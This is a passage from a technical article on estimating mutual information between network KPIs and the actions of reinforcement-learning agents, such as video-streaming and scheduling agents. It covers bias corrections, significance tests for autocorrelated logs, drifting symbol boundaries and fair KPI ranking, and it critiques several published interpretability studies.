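| Below 0.05 | 1.439 | 1.325 | 1.410 | 1.407 | 1.407 |
| Above 0.3 | 2.586 | −1.153 | 2.519 | 2.447 | 2.402 |
| Above 0.9 | 2.941 | −2.462 | 2.935 | 2.888 | 2.876 |

At low occupancy the corrections are small and harmless. Even the largest, Miller–Madow, is on average smaller than the variation between networks trained from different random starting points. At high occupancy, Miller–Madow gives negative values, which are impossible for mutual information, so its failure is obvious. The other three corrections fail without any visible sign because they barely change the plug-in estimate. When almost every region holds a single sample, knowing the region identifies the sample and therefore its class, so the plug-in estimate approaches the entropy of the class labels (about 2.945 bits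 in the bottom row) regardless of what the network has learned.

Repeating the experiment doesn't reveal the problem either. The spread between training runs fell from 0.148 bits at low occupancy to 0.025 bits at occupancies above 0.3, so the estimates agreed most closely where their errors were largest. The occupancy of a KPI's table is the number of symbols that appear divided by the number of decisions. For 45 symbols and 1,000 decisions it is 0.045, just inside the range where the corrections worked. If 35 symbols appear in a log of 100 decisions, it is 0.35, and no correction in the comparison would help.

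For tables between these extremes, Hernández and Samengo (2019), in *Estimating the Mutual Information Between Two Discrete, Asymmetric Variables with Limited Samples*, propose a Bayesian method suited to pairing a variable that has many values, such as a KPI symbol, with one that has few values and plenty of data, such as a bitrate. The method assumes that the action frequencies for each symbol scatter around the overall action frequencies, and it estimates the amount of scatter from symbols that occur at least twice. The estimate of mutual information rises if the actions after a repeated symbol are more alike than the overall frequencies would suggest. Because the method needs repeated symbols, the minimum number of decisions is roughly the square root of the number of symbols when all symbols are equally common. This is about seven decisions for a 45-symbol KPI and about 2,000 for the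 4.1 million joint symbols of four such KPIs.

### Testing for significance

A corrected estimate above zero may still be due to chance. If the KPI and the action are independent, 2NÎ approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with (r − 1)(c − 1) degrees of freedom. Its mean equals its degrees of freedom, which gives the same chance level as before. For the 32 decisions above, 2NÎ is 11.1 with four degrees of freedom. Under independence, a value at least this high has a probability of 2.6%. The approximation is rough here because some cells have an expected count of only 2.

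Using the uncorrected estimate in a chi-squared test does not lead to too many false positives, because the test's threshold already includes the chance level. Bâ warns of this problem in one passage, but a later derivation by Bâ shows that subtracting the same amount from the estimate and the threshold leaves the decision unchanged.

The chi-squared formula applies only under independence. *On the use of Mutual Information for Testing Independence* (2025) approximates the sampling error by a normal variable plus a combination of chi-squared variables, and shows that the normal part vanishes under independence. When a KPI carries information, the normal part usually dominates in a large log and shrinks only as 1/√N. The margin of error for an informative KPI is therefore wider than the standard deviations in the table above.

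A *shuffle test* avoids the approximation. The engineer keeps the symbols in place, puts the actions in random order, and recomputes the mutual information. Shuffling breaks any link between the two but preserves how often each symbol and each action occurs. After B shuffles, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffled values at least as high as the real one) ÷ (B + 1).

Adding one counts the real order among the possible orders, so the p-value is never zero. With the 199 shuffles used in *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks* (2026), the smallest possible p-value is 0.005. The average of the shuffled values gives the chance level without a formula.

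For the dice, Pethel and Hahs put the 5% threshold at 0.42 bits, while the chi-squared approximation gives 0.36 bits and would reject independence too often. Their shuffle test gave 503 false positives in 10,000 repetitions, where 500 were expected. An engineer who tests twenty irrelevant KPIs at the 5% level should still expect one false positive.

The association between KPI states and actions can be significant even if training did not produce it. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* reports a control experiment in which networks were trained with randomly permuted class labels. The wide network classified only 15.9% of test inputs correctly, yet the regions into which it divided the inputs still carried 2.433 of a possible 2.639 bits about the true class. A fine enough division of the inputs separates the classes even if the network has learned nothing about them. An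 untrained agent's actions can likewise vary with its inputs. Running an untrained copy of the network in the same environment would show how much of the mutual information was there before training.

### Ranking KPIs fairly

In a large log, nearly every KPI passes a significance test. With 100,000 decisions, a 45-symbol KPI passes with only 0.002 bits of mutual information. To rank the KPIs, an engineer needs a score that can be compared across KPIs with different numbers of symbols.

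Romano, Vinh and colleagues (2015) show in *A Framework to Adjust Dependency Measure Estimates for Chance* how strongly the number of categories affects the score. They compared two variables unrelated to a yes-or-no outcome, one with two categories and one with three. On a measure similar to mutual information, the variable with three categories scored higher 70% of the time in samples of 100.

Subtracting the chance level makes the average score of an irrelevant KPI zero, but a KPI with more symbols also has a more variable score, so it still comes out on top too often. Dividing by the standard deviation gives a *z-score*, which measures how far the estimate lies above the chance level compared with its usual variation. Steck proposes a different score, called *standardized information*:

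√(2NÎ) − √d, where d = (r − 1)(c − 1).

The table compares the scores for two hypothetical KPIs.

| Log and KPI | Plug-in (bits) | Minus chance level (bits) | Z-score | Standardized information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 decisions, 45 symbols | 0.200 | 0.041 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 decisions, 5 symbols | 0.050 | 0.036 | 7.8 | 3.9 |
| 100,000 decisions, 45 symbols | 0.202 | 0.200 | 1,322 | 152 |
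| 100,000 decisions, 5 symbols | 0.150 | 0.150 | 3,288 | 140 |

In the small log, the 45-symbol KPI has four times the plug-in value of the 5-symbol KPI. It stays slightly ahead after subtracting the chance level, but the evidence for the 5-symbol KPI is much stronger, and both standardized scores rank the 5-symbol KPI first. In the large log, chance hardly matters, and the 45-symbol KPI carries more information. The z-score still ranks it second because the z-score measures the strength of the evidence, which is higher for the KPI with fewer symbols. Standardized information ranks the 45-symbol KPI first because, for large logs, this score depends only on the mutual information and the number of decisions. P-values could not rank the two KPIs here because both would be so small that a computer would round them to zero.

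Romano and colleagues found that standardised scores are also fair only when there is no real dependence. They instead subtract the value that an irrelevant variable would exceed with a chosen probability α, and suggest checking how the ranking changes with α. For the small log above, subtracting the 5% thresholds leaves 0.016 bits for the 45-symbol KPI and 0.027 bits for the other KPI, whereas subtracting the averages ranked them in the opposite order. If the order depends on α, the log is too short to determine which KPI shares more information with the actions.

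They also tested whether fairer rankings improve random forests, which are classifiers made of many decision trees that repeatedly choose the variable most closely related to the class. Standardising the scores improved the forests overall across 19 data sets. On HIV data, where variables had up to 21 categories, the area under the curve, a measure of classification quality, rose from 84.1% to 89.3%.

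### Successive decisions are not independent

The formulas and the ordinary shuffle test assume that decisions are independent, but consecutive decisions in an agent's log often aren't. A full buffer usually stays full for a while, and an agent that avoids changes in quality often repeats its last bitrate. If the buffer is High and the bitrate is 1,200 kbps for twenty decisions in a row, the log contains closer to one independent observation of that pairing than twenty.

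Pethel and Hahs repeated their test with two independent dice, each of which repeated its last result half the time and otherwise moved up or down by one. With 150 rolls, the most common estimate was about 0.2 bits, although the formula gives a chance level of 0.12. The ordinary shuffle test found a significant association in 489 of 1,000 trials, when it should have found about 50. Shuffling had destroyed the dependence between successive rolls, so the mutual information estimates from the shuffled data were too low. *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks* describes the same failure for random walks, and *Time Series Correlations and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) warns that simple shuffling of time series gives p-values that are too small.

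A standard approximation shows how much the runs reduce the effective sample size. Suppose two independent series each have two values, and the correlation between readings k steps apart is aᵏ in one and bᵏ in the other. The variance of their sample correlation is then (1 + ab)/(1 − ab) times as high as for independent readings. If a and b are both 0.9, the factor is 9.5, so 300 decisions are equivalent to about 30 independent ones. The chance level rises by the same factor, and the Miller–Madow correction removes only about a tenth of it.

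Harris (2020), in *A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series*, keeps the runs intact by shifting one series in time. The engineer takes the middle part of the symbol sequence and computes its mutual information with the simultaneous actions, then repeats the calculation with the actions shifted by 1 to 19 steps in each direction, which gives 39 values in all. If the real alignment gives the highest value, the association is significant at the 5% level. Harris proves that 1 in 20 is the best guarantee for 19 steps either way, even though there are 39 values. More shifts give a stronger guarantee, such as 1 in 100 for 99 steps either way. The test works for any measure of association, but at least one series must be stationary, meaning that its statistical behaviour doesn't change over time.

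Harris simulated two-valued series of 300 steps in which values strongly tended to repeat from one step to the next. When the series were independent, a standard test for count tables usually found an association, while the shift test found one in 10 of 1,000 cases. The shift test detected a real association in 869 of 1,000 cases.

Other methods also preserve the runs. An engineer can shift the whole action sequence and move the part that passes the end to the beginning. *False positive control in time series coincidence detection* (2025) treats this as a shuffle test that allows only circular shifts. The engineer can also shuffle long blocks, for instance by pairing the KPI readings from one video with the actions from another. Pethel and Hahs generate random sequences with the same number of each transition as the original, which reduced the false positives for the dice with memory to 44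 in 1,000. They note that their method does not work for conditional mutual information. The engineer can average the values from any of these methods to get a chance level that accounts for the runs, and subtract it instead of the Miller–Madow term.

None of these tests can show that the agent uses a KPI. The agent described earlier, which ignores its buffer but tends to repeat its last bitrate, could still give a significant result for the buffer.

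### Symbols that change their meaning

SIA keeps updating the boundaries between its levels, so a count table can combine decisions in which the same symbol stood for different readings. Suppose a simplified symbolizer has two levels, Low and High, and the agent picks the higher of two bitrates whenever throughput exceeds 10 Mbps. In the first half of the log, throughput is 5 or 15 Mbps equally often, and the boundary is at 10. In the second half, throughput is 20 or 30 Mbps, and the boundary has moved to 25. The agent now always picks the higher bitrate, even when the symbol is Low.

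Over the whole log, the agent picks each bitrate half the time when the symbol is Low and always picks the higher one when it is High, which gives a mutual information of 0.311 bits. With a fixed boundary at 10 Mbps, the symbol would determine every action and the mutual information would be 0.811 bits, so the drift has reduced it by more than half.

Drift can also increase the estimated mutual information for reasons unrelated to the policy's use of the KPI. After a lasting rise in the number of users, for example, SIA's boundaries adjust slowly, and most new readings count as High or VeryHigh. The symbol then partly records whether a decision came early or late in the log. If the agent's behaviour changed over the same period for another reason, the number of users will appear to carry information about its actions. A shift test would not reliably detect this, because neither series is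 stationary.

SIA updates its boundaries continuously because it explains decisions as they happen, but a global explanation can wait until the log is complete. If the log contains the raw readings, the engineer can set the boundaries once, relabel all the readings and compare the result with the one from the original labels. Splitting the log into shorter periods also reduces drift within each period, but it raises the chance level. For a 45-symbol KPI, the formula gives a chance level of 0.159 bits for 1,000 decisions and 0.79 bits for each of five periods of 200.

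### Using the policy's own probabilities

An engineer who can run the policy network can count action probabilities instead of sampled actions. Suppose the network gave 300 kbps a probability of 70% and 1,200 kbps a probability of 30%, and the agent chose 1,200 kbps. Instead of adding 1 to the cell for 1,200 kbps, the engineer adds 0.7 to the cell for 300 kbps and 0.3 to the cell for 1,200 kbps. The table then estimates the same mutual information without the randomness of sampling each action.

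The benefit of using action probabilities instead of sampled actions depends on how random the policy is. If the policy gives the same probabilities in every state, all rows of the table have identical proportions and the estimate is exactly zero. With sampled actions, the chance level for a 45-symbol KPI is 0.159 bits. The agent in an earlier example picked the lower bitrate 90% of the time when its buffer was low and 10% of the time when its buffer was high. For that agent, using probabilities lowers the chance level of an irrelevant KPI by 36%. For a deterministic policy, the estimate stays the same because the probabilities are already 0 or 1.

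The remaining error comes from the limited number of states in the log. The Miller–Madow correction assumes sampled actions, so it would subtract too much here. Shifting or shuffling the lists of probabilities gives a suitable chance level.

### The number of levels

SIA uses five levels as a compromise, since having too few makes explanations too general and having more lengthens the *cold start*, the initial period with too few observations of each symbol. Jabbari and colleagues prefer an odd number because it provides a middle level. They suggest filling the records from earlier logs to shorten the cold start.

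The chance level puts numbers on this trade-off. The table assumes six actions, three directions and three trends.

| Levels | Symbols | Chance level after 1,000 decisions (bits) | Decisions needed for a chance level of 0.01 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27 | 0.094 | 9,400 |
| 5 | 45 | 0.159 | 15,900 |
| 7 | 63 | 0.224 | 22,400 |

With four-second chunks, collecting 15,900 decisions takes almost 18 hours of video, and more is needed if successive decisions are closely related. An engineer with a shorter log can drop the direction and the trend and keep only the five levels, which lowers the chance level after 1,000 decisions to 0.014 bits. By the data-processing inequality, the levels alone cannot carry more information about the actions than the full symbols do, so if the mutual information between levels and actions is well above chance, the full symbols must be informative too.

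Trying several numbers of levels and keeping the highest score is an unfair way to choose, because it can make unrelated variables look related. The Maximal Information Coefficient, a measure of association, similarly searches many ways of dividing two variables into bands and keeps the highest normalised mutual information. It ranges from 0 to 1, and Romano and colleagues found that for independent variables it averaged 0.36 with 20 data points and 0.25 with 80.

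Choosing the number of levels remains risky even after a correction is applied. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* checked whether binned estimates ranked a set of image classifiers in the same way as its own measure. With the Miller–Madow correction, the correlation was 0.69 for 8 bins per unit of the network, −0.57 for 16 and −0.89 for 30, because the correction had become large enough to reverse the ranking. The number of bins multiplies across the units of a layer, so those tables were much sparser than the tables for a single KPI. An engineer can avoid the problem by fixing the number of levels before looking at the scores. Otherwise, the shuffle test has to repeat the search for the best number on every shuffled log.

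## Measurements on trained agents

Even a log long enough for a reliable estimate describes only one trained agent, and retraining could change the ranking of KPIs. Mutual information can also differ between two agents either because they choose actions differently or because they meet different situations. Both problems affect a study by Jabbari and colleagues, who measured three video-streaming agents, used mutual information to diagnose a fault in one agent's inputs, and then redesigned that agent.

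### Three versions of a streaming agent

All three agents are adapted from Pensieve. The reactive agent receives only past and current readings. The forecast-fed agent also receives forecasts of *bandwidth*, the capacity available on the network. The redesigned agent receives forecasts of bandwidth, throughput and download delay. Throughput, unlike bandwidth, is the rate at which earlier chunks arrived.

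| | Reactive | Forecast-fed | Redesigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth values | none listed | 3 past, 1 current, 4 future | 7 past, 1 current, 4 future |
| Throughput values | 7 past, 1 current | 7 past, 1 current | 7 past, 1 current, 4 future |
| Download delay | no forecast | no forecast | 7 past, 1 current, 4 future |
| Forecaster | none | PatchTST | MLP-RevIN |
| Reward compared with reactive agent | – | +1.7% | +3.4% |
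| Bitrate compared with reactive agent | – | +1.8% | +9.0% |

PatchTST is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, built for forecasting time series. MLP-RevIN is a much simpler network that removes the average and spread of the recent readings before forecasting and restores them afterwards. MLP-RevIN's forecasts were off by 20% on average, compared with 30% and 80% for two earlier throughput predictors, Xatu and Lumos. Jabbari and colleagues give no error figure for PatchTST, so the redesigned agent's bandwidth forecasts may have been better or worse than its predecessor's.

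The tests used two sets of recorded network conditions, one from 5G networks and one from commuter routes with 3G coverage. In the transition graphs for the 3G recordings, the forecast-fed agent stayed at 2,850 kbps for the next chunk 80.65% of the time, and the reactive agent did so 62.5% of the time. If these probabilities don't depend on how long the agent has already stayed, the average run at that bitrate lasts 5.2 chunks with forecasts and 2.7 without, or about 21 and 11 seconds. The forecast-fed agent was at peak quality 11.01% of the time, compared with 2.84% for the reactive agent. To rebuild its buffer, the forecast-fed agent dropped to 300 kbps, while the reactive agent dropped to 750 kbps.

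Because of these longer runs, the agent that switches less makes fewer independent decisions in a log of the same length, so its chance level may be higher. Comparing the agents' mutual information fairly would require a separate chance level for each.

### Where the information peaked

Jabbari and colleagues computed the mutual information between the action and each time step separately for inputs with a history or a forecast. Inputs with a single value, which they call static, include the buffer level, the last bitrate and the number of chunks remaining. These scored about the same in all three agents, but the scores for individual time steps differed. In the forecast-fed agent, the most informative bandwidth values about the action were the forecasts for one and two steps ahead. For throughput, the most informative value was from two steps in the past, even though the agent had the current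 reading.

Jabbari and colleagues conclude that the agent wrongly applied a pattern from the bandwidth input to the throughput history. They think it learned from bandwidth that the most useful values lie shortly before the end of the list, but the throughput list ends at the present.

The bandwidth forecast for two steps ahead and the throughput reading from two steps back are both sixth in their lists of eight values. The bandwidth list runs from three steps back to four steps ahead, and the throughput list runs from seven steps back to the present.

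It is less clear how the pattern would transfer from one input to the other. In the original Pensieve network, Mao and colleagues used separate filters for each history, so learning to weight the sixth bandwidth value would not automatically increase the weight of the sixth throughput value. SIA's adaptation may differ, but the explanation works only if some part of the network processes the two lists in the same way.

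A peak two steps back can also arise without any misreading. Suppose an agent averages the last five throughput readings and picks the higher of two bitrates when the average is above its median. Let the readings follow a normal distribution, with a correlation of 0.9 between neighbours, 0.81 between readings two steps apart, and so on. If each reading gets the label High or Low depending on whether it is above its median, the mutual information with the action is:

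| Steps back | Weight in the agent's average | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/5 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 1/5 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1/5 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 1/5 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 1/5 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.27 |

The agent gives the five readings equal weight, but the middle one scores highest because it correlates most closely with their average. The reading from five steps back carries 0.27 bits, although the agent doesn't use it. Such a policy is plausible, since one of the algorithms that Mao and colleagues compared with Pensieve predicts throughput from the harmonic mean of the last five downloads.

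An engineer could test the two explanations by retraining the forecast-fed agent with two past, one current and five future bandwidth values, which would put the forecast for two steps ahead in fifth place. If the agent transfers positions from one list to the other, and the bandwidth peak stays at two steps ahead, the throughput peak should move to three steps back. If the agent averages its recent throughput, the throughput peak should not move.

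The bandwidth peak is also weaker evidence that the agent uses its forecasts than it looks, because forecasts are computed from past readings, and the actions of any agent that reacts to those readings will correlate with the forecasts. A simple control would be to run the forecaster alongside the reactive agent, withhold the forecasts from the agent, and compute the mutual information between its actions and the forecasts. Only mutual information above this value would suggest that the forecast-fed agent uses its forecasts. Jabbari and colleagues report no such control. They also give no chance levels or error bars for their mutual information values, so a reader can't tell whether the difference between two neighbouring time steps is larger than the sampling error.

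Randomness in training adds to this uncertainty. Papadopoulos and Psannis (2026), in *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, measured the mutual information between observation and action in a game where players decide whether to contribute to a common pool. Each player sees only how many players contributed in the previous round. They repeated the training with different random seeds and concluded that a value from one run of a learning agent describes that run rather than the learning algorithm.

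The mutual information can differ between runs even for a fixed rule. One player in the game copies what the majority did in the previous round. Its observation fully determines its action, so the mutual information equals the entropy of its actions, which depends on how the other players behave. The value is 1 bit if the player contributes in half of the rounds, but 0.011 bits if it contributes in one round out of 1,000. An engineer who saw only the second figure could wrongly conclude that the player's action hardly depends on its observation.

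The difference between the reactive and the forecast-fed agent could therefore come from chance in training or from the situations each agent met. To rule out chance, an engineer would train perhaps ten agents of each version and record where the throughput peak lies for each agent.

### The gain after the redesign

The redesign gave bandwidth, throughput and delay the same layout of seven past values, one current value and four future values. According to Jabbari and colleagues, this corrected the misalignment. The redesigned agent's reward was 1.7% higher than the forecast-fed agent's (1.034 ÷ 1.017), and its bitrate was 7.1% higher (1.090 ÷ 1.018).

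However, besides changing the alignment, the redesign replaced the forecaster, added forecasts of throughput and delay, and gave the agent four more past bandwidth values. Each of these changes could raise the reward even if the original agent had not misread its inputs, so the gain is only weak evidence for the diagnosis.

A cleaner test would keep the redesigned agent's information and change only the layout. For example, an engineer could pad each list to 16 places and put the throughput values four places later than the bandwidth values. If misalignment is harmful, agents trained on the shifted lists should earn less reward than agents trained on aligned lists of the same length.

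Jabbari and colleagues report p < 0.01 for both agents' gains but do not name the test or the number of training runs. If they trained each version once and compared its results across many videos, the p-value shows only that these particular agents differ, not that the redesigned version would beat the reactive one again if both were retrained.

Bitrate rose by 9.0% but reward by only 3.4%. This difference matters to viewers because it implies larger penalties for stalls and changes in quality, if quality is proportional to bitrate as in the simplest version of Pensieve's reward. Let Q be the reactive agent's total quality. The redesigned agent gained 0.09Q in quality. Reward is quality minus penalties, so the reactive agent's reward cannot exceed Q, and the redesigned agent's gain in reward was at most 0.034Q. The penalties must therefore have grown by at least 0.056Q, or 62% of the added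 quality. Jabbari and colleagues show a forecast-fed agent cutting stalling time by 53% in an introductory example with a sudden drop in bandwidth, but their overall comparison does not separate stalls from the rest of the reward.

*Interpreting Anticipatory Deep Reinforcement Learning for Proactive Mobile Network Control*, a follow-up poster by the same group (Jabbari, Duttagupta and colleagues, 2026), reports an average reward gain of 3% for a Pensieve agent with throughput forecasts on 5G recordings. The agent spent more time at high bitrates and made fewer unnecessary switches. The gain is close to the redesigned agent's 3.4% and supports the claim that forecasts help such agents a little. The poster adds less support for the diagnosis, because the gain could come from the forecasts themselves and the same team used the same tool.

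### Results from SIA's other tools

In the SIA study, Jabbari and colleagues found a flaw in an agent that schedules seven users of a multi-antenna base station. They found it by graphing the agent's transitions between actions rather than by measuring mutual information. The agent's most likely action was to give all resources to the group of users with the best channels. That action earned an average reward of 0.73, while giving the group 85% of resources earned 0.80.

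They trace the problem to the reward, half of which depends on Jain's fairness index. For n users who have received amounts x, the index is (Σx)² ÷ (nΣx²), and it equals 1 when all have received the same amount. The reward applies the index to all the data sent so far, so each new transmission changes it less as the totals grow. If seven users have received 10 units each and one of them gets 10 more, the index falls from 1 to 0.914. If they have received 1,000 units each, the same 10 units lower it by only about 0.00001. The agent then has almost no incentive to consider fairness.

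More than one group was present in only 17% of time steps, and in 72% of those the agent diverted resources from the best group, which caused interference. The average rewards of 0.73 and 0.80 may therefore come from quite different situations, so the gap between them does not show how much the agent would gain by switching from one action to the other. Mutual information would have been a poor tool for finding this flaw in the policy because it measures how closely actions depend on KPIs but does not include the reward. It would also be high for the group labels if the agent could allocate resources only to groups that are present.

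The other result is a 25.7% increase in cumulative reward for an agent that divides radio capacity among types of traffic. It came from SIA's *action refiner*, which also raised the antenna-scheduling agent's reward by 12.0%. For each KPI with a forecast, the refiner finds the action that earned the highest average reward in the past when the KPI moved from its current symbol to the forecast symbol. If that average exceeds the expected reward of the agent's own choice by more than a threshold, set to 3%, the refiner replaces the agent's action with the one it found. The refiner uses the same symbols and counts as the mutual information but never computes it, so these gains don't confirm that the KPIs with the highest mutual information matter most.

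Jabbari and colleagues also tracked the Influence Score, SIA's local explanation, while the reactive agent streamed videos over 5G recordings. For the first 80% of a video, the last bitrate had the highest score, about 0.3. In the final part, the score of the number of chunks remaining tripled to about 0.45. They explain that the agent can take more risks near the end because fewer remaining chunks could stall. A single mutual information value for the whole video would hide this change. An engineer could compute separate values for the early part and the end, but the smaller counts would raise the chance level of each. The number of chunks remaining also tracks time, so anything that changes steadily during a video, such as a filling buffer, will make it appear informative.

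### State–action information during training

Other studies measured the mutual information between the whole state and the action. This cannot rank KPIs, but it shows how mutual information changes when an agent learns or its equipment fails. In *Mutual Information Tracks Policy Coherence in Reinforcement Learning*, Reid, Hafez and Nazeri (2025) trained an agent to move a simulated robot arm to a target. They divided the distance to the target in each of three dimensions into 10 bins, giving 1,000 possible states, and the movement commands in each dimension into 7 levels, giving 343 possible actions.

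Over 200,000 training steps, the mutual information between state and action rose from 0.84 to 2.83 bits. The entropy of the actions fell from 8.37 to 6.68 bits, so the state accounted for 42% of it, up from 10%. The number of steps the arm needed to reach the target fell from about 450 to about 4. Reid and colleagues conclude that the policy became more selective and closely tied to the state. They report the same pattern in all four training runs but give figures for only one.

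Chance could account for most of the initial value. The first estimate uses 5,000 steps, and nearly all 343 actions occurred because the untrained agent moved almost at random. If only 18 of the 1,000 states occurred, the chance level would be 0.84 bits. Each later estimate includes all earlier steps, so the chance level falls as the log grows and cannot explain the reported rise. With 200,000 steps and 100 occupied states, it would be only about 0.12 bits.

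Pooling all the steps could inflate the final value. Suppose an agent ignored its state throughout training, but met only distant targets and always moved left in the first half, then met only near targets and always moved right in the second. The mutual information is zero within each half but 1 bit in the pooled log, because target distance and action both changed between the halves. In Reid and colleagues' experiment, both the states and the actions changed as the arm learned, so the 2.83 bits describe the whole training history, including its random beginning. A long run of the final policy alone would give a value for that policy.

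Papadopoulos and Psannis show that such drift can badly mislead a significance test. They paired learning agents from separate runs, which could not have influenced each other, and tested whether one agent's actions helped predict the other's next action beyond what the other's own last action revealed. With the whole training period included, an ordinary shuffle test found an influence in all 2,000 pairs, because all agents explored less as training went on. Leaving out the period of declining exploration reduced the false-positive rate to 3.05%. In a second game, the rate was still 11.8% after this step, since some agents had not settled. Shuffling only within short blocks of training time gave rates close to the intended 5% in both games. An engineer who measures KPIs during training could use the same kind of shuffle, but it is simpler to wait until training has ended and the policy no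 longer changes.

### Information as a fault detector

Reid and colleagues then froze the trained policy and added noise to either its actions, to imitate a worn motor, or its observations, to imitate a faulty sensor. They compared windows of 2,000 steps before and after the fault. The table gives the changes in bits at the same noise level.

| Mutual information between | Noisy actions | Noisy observations |
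|---|---|---|
| State and action | +0.003 | −0.058 |
| Action and next state | −0.177 | −0.668 |
| State with action, and next state | −0.119 | −0.589 |
| State and next state | −0.80 | −1.83 |

When the observations are noisy, the mutual information between state and action drops by only about 2% of the 2.83 bits measured at the end of training, although Reid and colleagues describe the drop as pronounced. The clear changes are in the quantities that include the next state. In both tests, the number of different actions per window also fell from about 150 to 61. With 27 to 38 occupied states, this would lower the mutual information expected by chance between state and action by roughly 0.6 to 0.8 bits, far more than the reported changes in the measured value.

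It makes sense that the mutual information between state and action is a poor fault detector. A frozen policy responds to a given input with the same probabilities before and after a fault, so the mutual information can change only if the agent receives different inputs or receives them in different proportions. For a single KPI, it can also change if the same KPI values occur alongside different values of the other KPIs. If the buffer's mutual information with the bitrate falls after a network upgrade, the policy may be unchanged and the buffer may run low less often.

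In a follow-up study, *The Informational Cost of Agency*, Hafez, Reid and Nazeri (2026) switched to a measure of the whole loop. They divided the information that state and action together carry about the next state by the sum of the entropies of state, action and next state. This ratio cannot exceed 0.5, because the information is at most H(S) + H(A) and at most H(S′), and the smaller of two numbers is at most half their sum. They trained 21 agents to control a simulated running robot and exposed each to eight disturbances, such as stronger gravity or noisy sensors. A monitor based on the ratio and three related quantities detected 89.3% of the 168 disturbances, while a monitor based on reward detected 44.0%.

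The monitor raises an alarm if any of the four quantities moves more than three standard deviations from its usual value in any window. About 700 windows followed each disturbance. If a quantity were normally distributed, it would cross the limit by chance in about two of these windows. Hafez and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure false alarms on separate undisturbed runs. Some of the 89.3% could therefore be false alarms that happened to follow a disturbance, although the reward monitor had as many windows and raised far fewer alarms.

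They used three equal-width bins for each variable because four made the estimates unreliable, and percentile-based bins gave flat, uninformative curves. Percentile bins keep each variable's entropy nearly constant, so they hide changes in how widely its readings vary. SIA's percentile bands are therefore better suited to ranking KPIs than to detecting a change in how one of them behaves.

### Limiting how much information a policy uses

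Wu and Sims controlled the amount of information directly, through the penalty for policy complexity in their algorithm, MI-SARSA. They varied the penalty's strength from 0 to 5 and used 50 random seeds for each strength. They trained each agent for 1,000 attempts, then measured its reward over another 100. Because the groups differed only in the penalty, the lower rewards under a strong penalty are an effect of the penalty, which an association across agents that differed in other ways could not show.

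In a second experiment, the agents faced a sequence of 20 related grids, with the holes or other hazards in new places each time, and had 100 attempts at each. Wu and Sims compared the first 20 attempts at a new grid with the last 20 at the previous one. Agents with a weak penalty lost more reward at each change than agents with a strong penalty, but reached a higher reward by the end of each grid. Under a strong penalty, the reward sometimes rose at the change. Wu and Sims warn that such a rise does not necessarily mean that the agent transferred its skills well, because a heavily penalised agent learned so slowly that it was still improving when the grid changed.

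These results suggest that a high total can be a warning as well as a good sign, because the policy may depend on details that will change. For a network agent, a useful check would be whether high mutual information with a KPI persists in recordings from another city or type of network. But the agents in these experiments had only one input, their position on the grid, so the results cannot show which inputs to check when an agent has several.

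MI-SARSA could be adapted to rank KPIs by retraining the agent with a penalty on the information it uses from one KPI at a time. The loss of reward would show how much that KPI helps with the task, but not how much an existing agent relies on it. If throughput and download delay carry nearly the same information, an agent penalised for using throughput can learn to use delay instead and lose almost no reward, even if the original agent relied on throughput alone.

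### When the agent changes its own data

An agent's choices also determine which situations are in its log. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) separated this effect from changes in how an agent processes its observations. The study used agents with an *actor*, which chooses actions, and a *critic*, which estimates future reward and is used only in training. The actor and critic can share the network layers that turn an image into a list of features, or each can have its own.

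They trained agents on Procgen, a set of 16 video games with randomly generated levels, and measured the information in the agents' features. The table shows how this information changed when the actor and critic had separate features instead of shared ones.

| Information in the features about | Actor | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| Future reward | +37% | +41% |
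| The action, given features before and after it | +23% | −48% |
| The next step's features | −96% | +324% |

The actor's features became more informative about actions and less informative about the particular level, while the critic's features became specialised for predicting what comes next. Garcin and colleagues report 95% confidence intervals across games, which the SIA study lacks. However, their action measure uses the features from both before and after the action. The measure can therefore be high because the action had a visible effect, even if the features before it did not influence the choice. SIA's measure should use only the symbol from before the action, so the two figures measure different things.

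The 37% increase in the actor's information about future reward was surprising, because the actor was no longer trained to predict reward once the networks were separated. Garcin and colleagues considered whether the actor had become better at extracting this information or the critic had steered the actor towards situations whose images contain more of it. To tell these apart, they divided the information in the features by the information in the images. This fraction hardly changed while the information in the images rose, so the increase came from the agent collecting different data.

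Garcin and colleagues' estimator sometimes underestimated the information in an image, which could push the fraction above 1. The data-processing inequality rules out such values, so they capped the fraction at 1. A table of symbol counts is less prone to this error, but a fair comparison between agents must use the same situations for each.

SIA's three streaming agents could be compared on the same recorded situations. Each agent's bitrate choices affect the buffer levels it later meets, so its log contains a different mix of situations. An engineer could take situations from one log, add the forecasts that some of the agents need, pass them through all three networks, and compute each KPI's mutual information with the action from each network's action probabilities. If the throughput peak still lay two steps back only in the forecast-fed agent, the difference would have to come from its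 policy, not from the situations it had met.

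## Redundant indicators and indicators that act only together

Passing the same situations through all three networks would make their scores comparable, but each score would still cover only one KPI, while the policy takes all its KPIs as input together. A KPI can therefore score high even if the policy doesn't use it, or score zero even if the policy does. Small agents built with known rules show both errors clearly, because the rules specify which KPIs each agent uses.

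### A KPI that copies another

Suppose an agent chooses between two bitrates using only bandwidth, which is Low or High equally often. It picks the lower bitrate when bandwidth is Low and the higher one when it is High, so bandwidth scores 1 bit. The agent ignores throughput, but the throughput symbol matches the bandwidth symbol in 90% of decisions at either level. The bitrate can therefore be guessed from throughput alone with 90% accuracy. This leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty, so throughput scores 0.531 bits.

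*Conditional mutual information* exposes the copy. It measures how much KPI j reduces uncertainty about the action once an observer already knows KPI k:

I(Sⱼ; A | Sₖ) = H(A|Sₖ) − H(A|Sₖ, Sⱼ).

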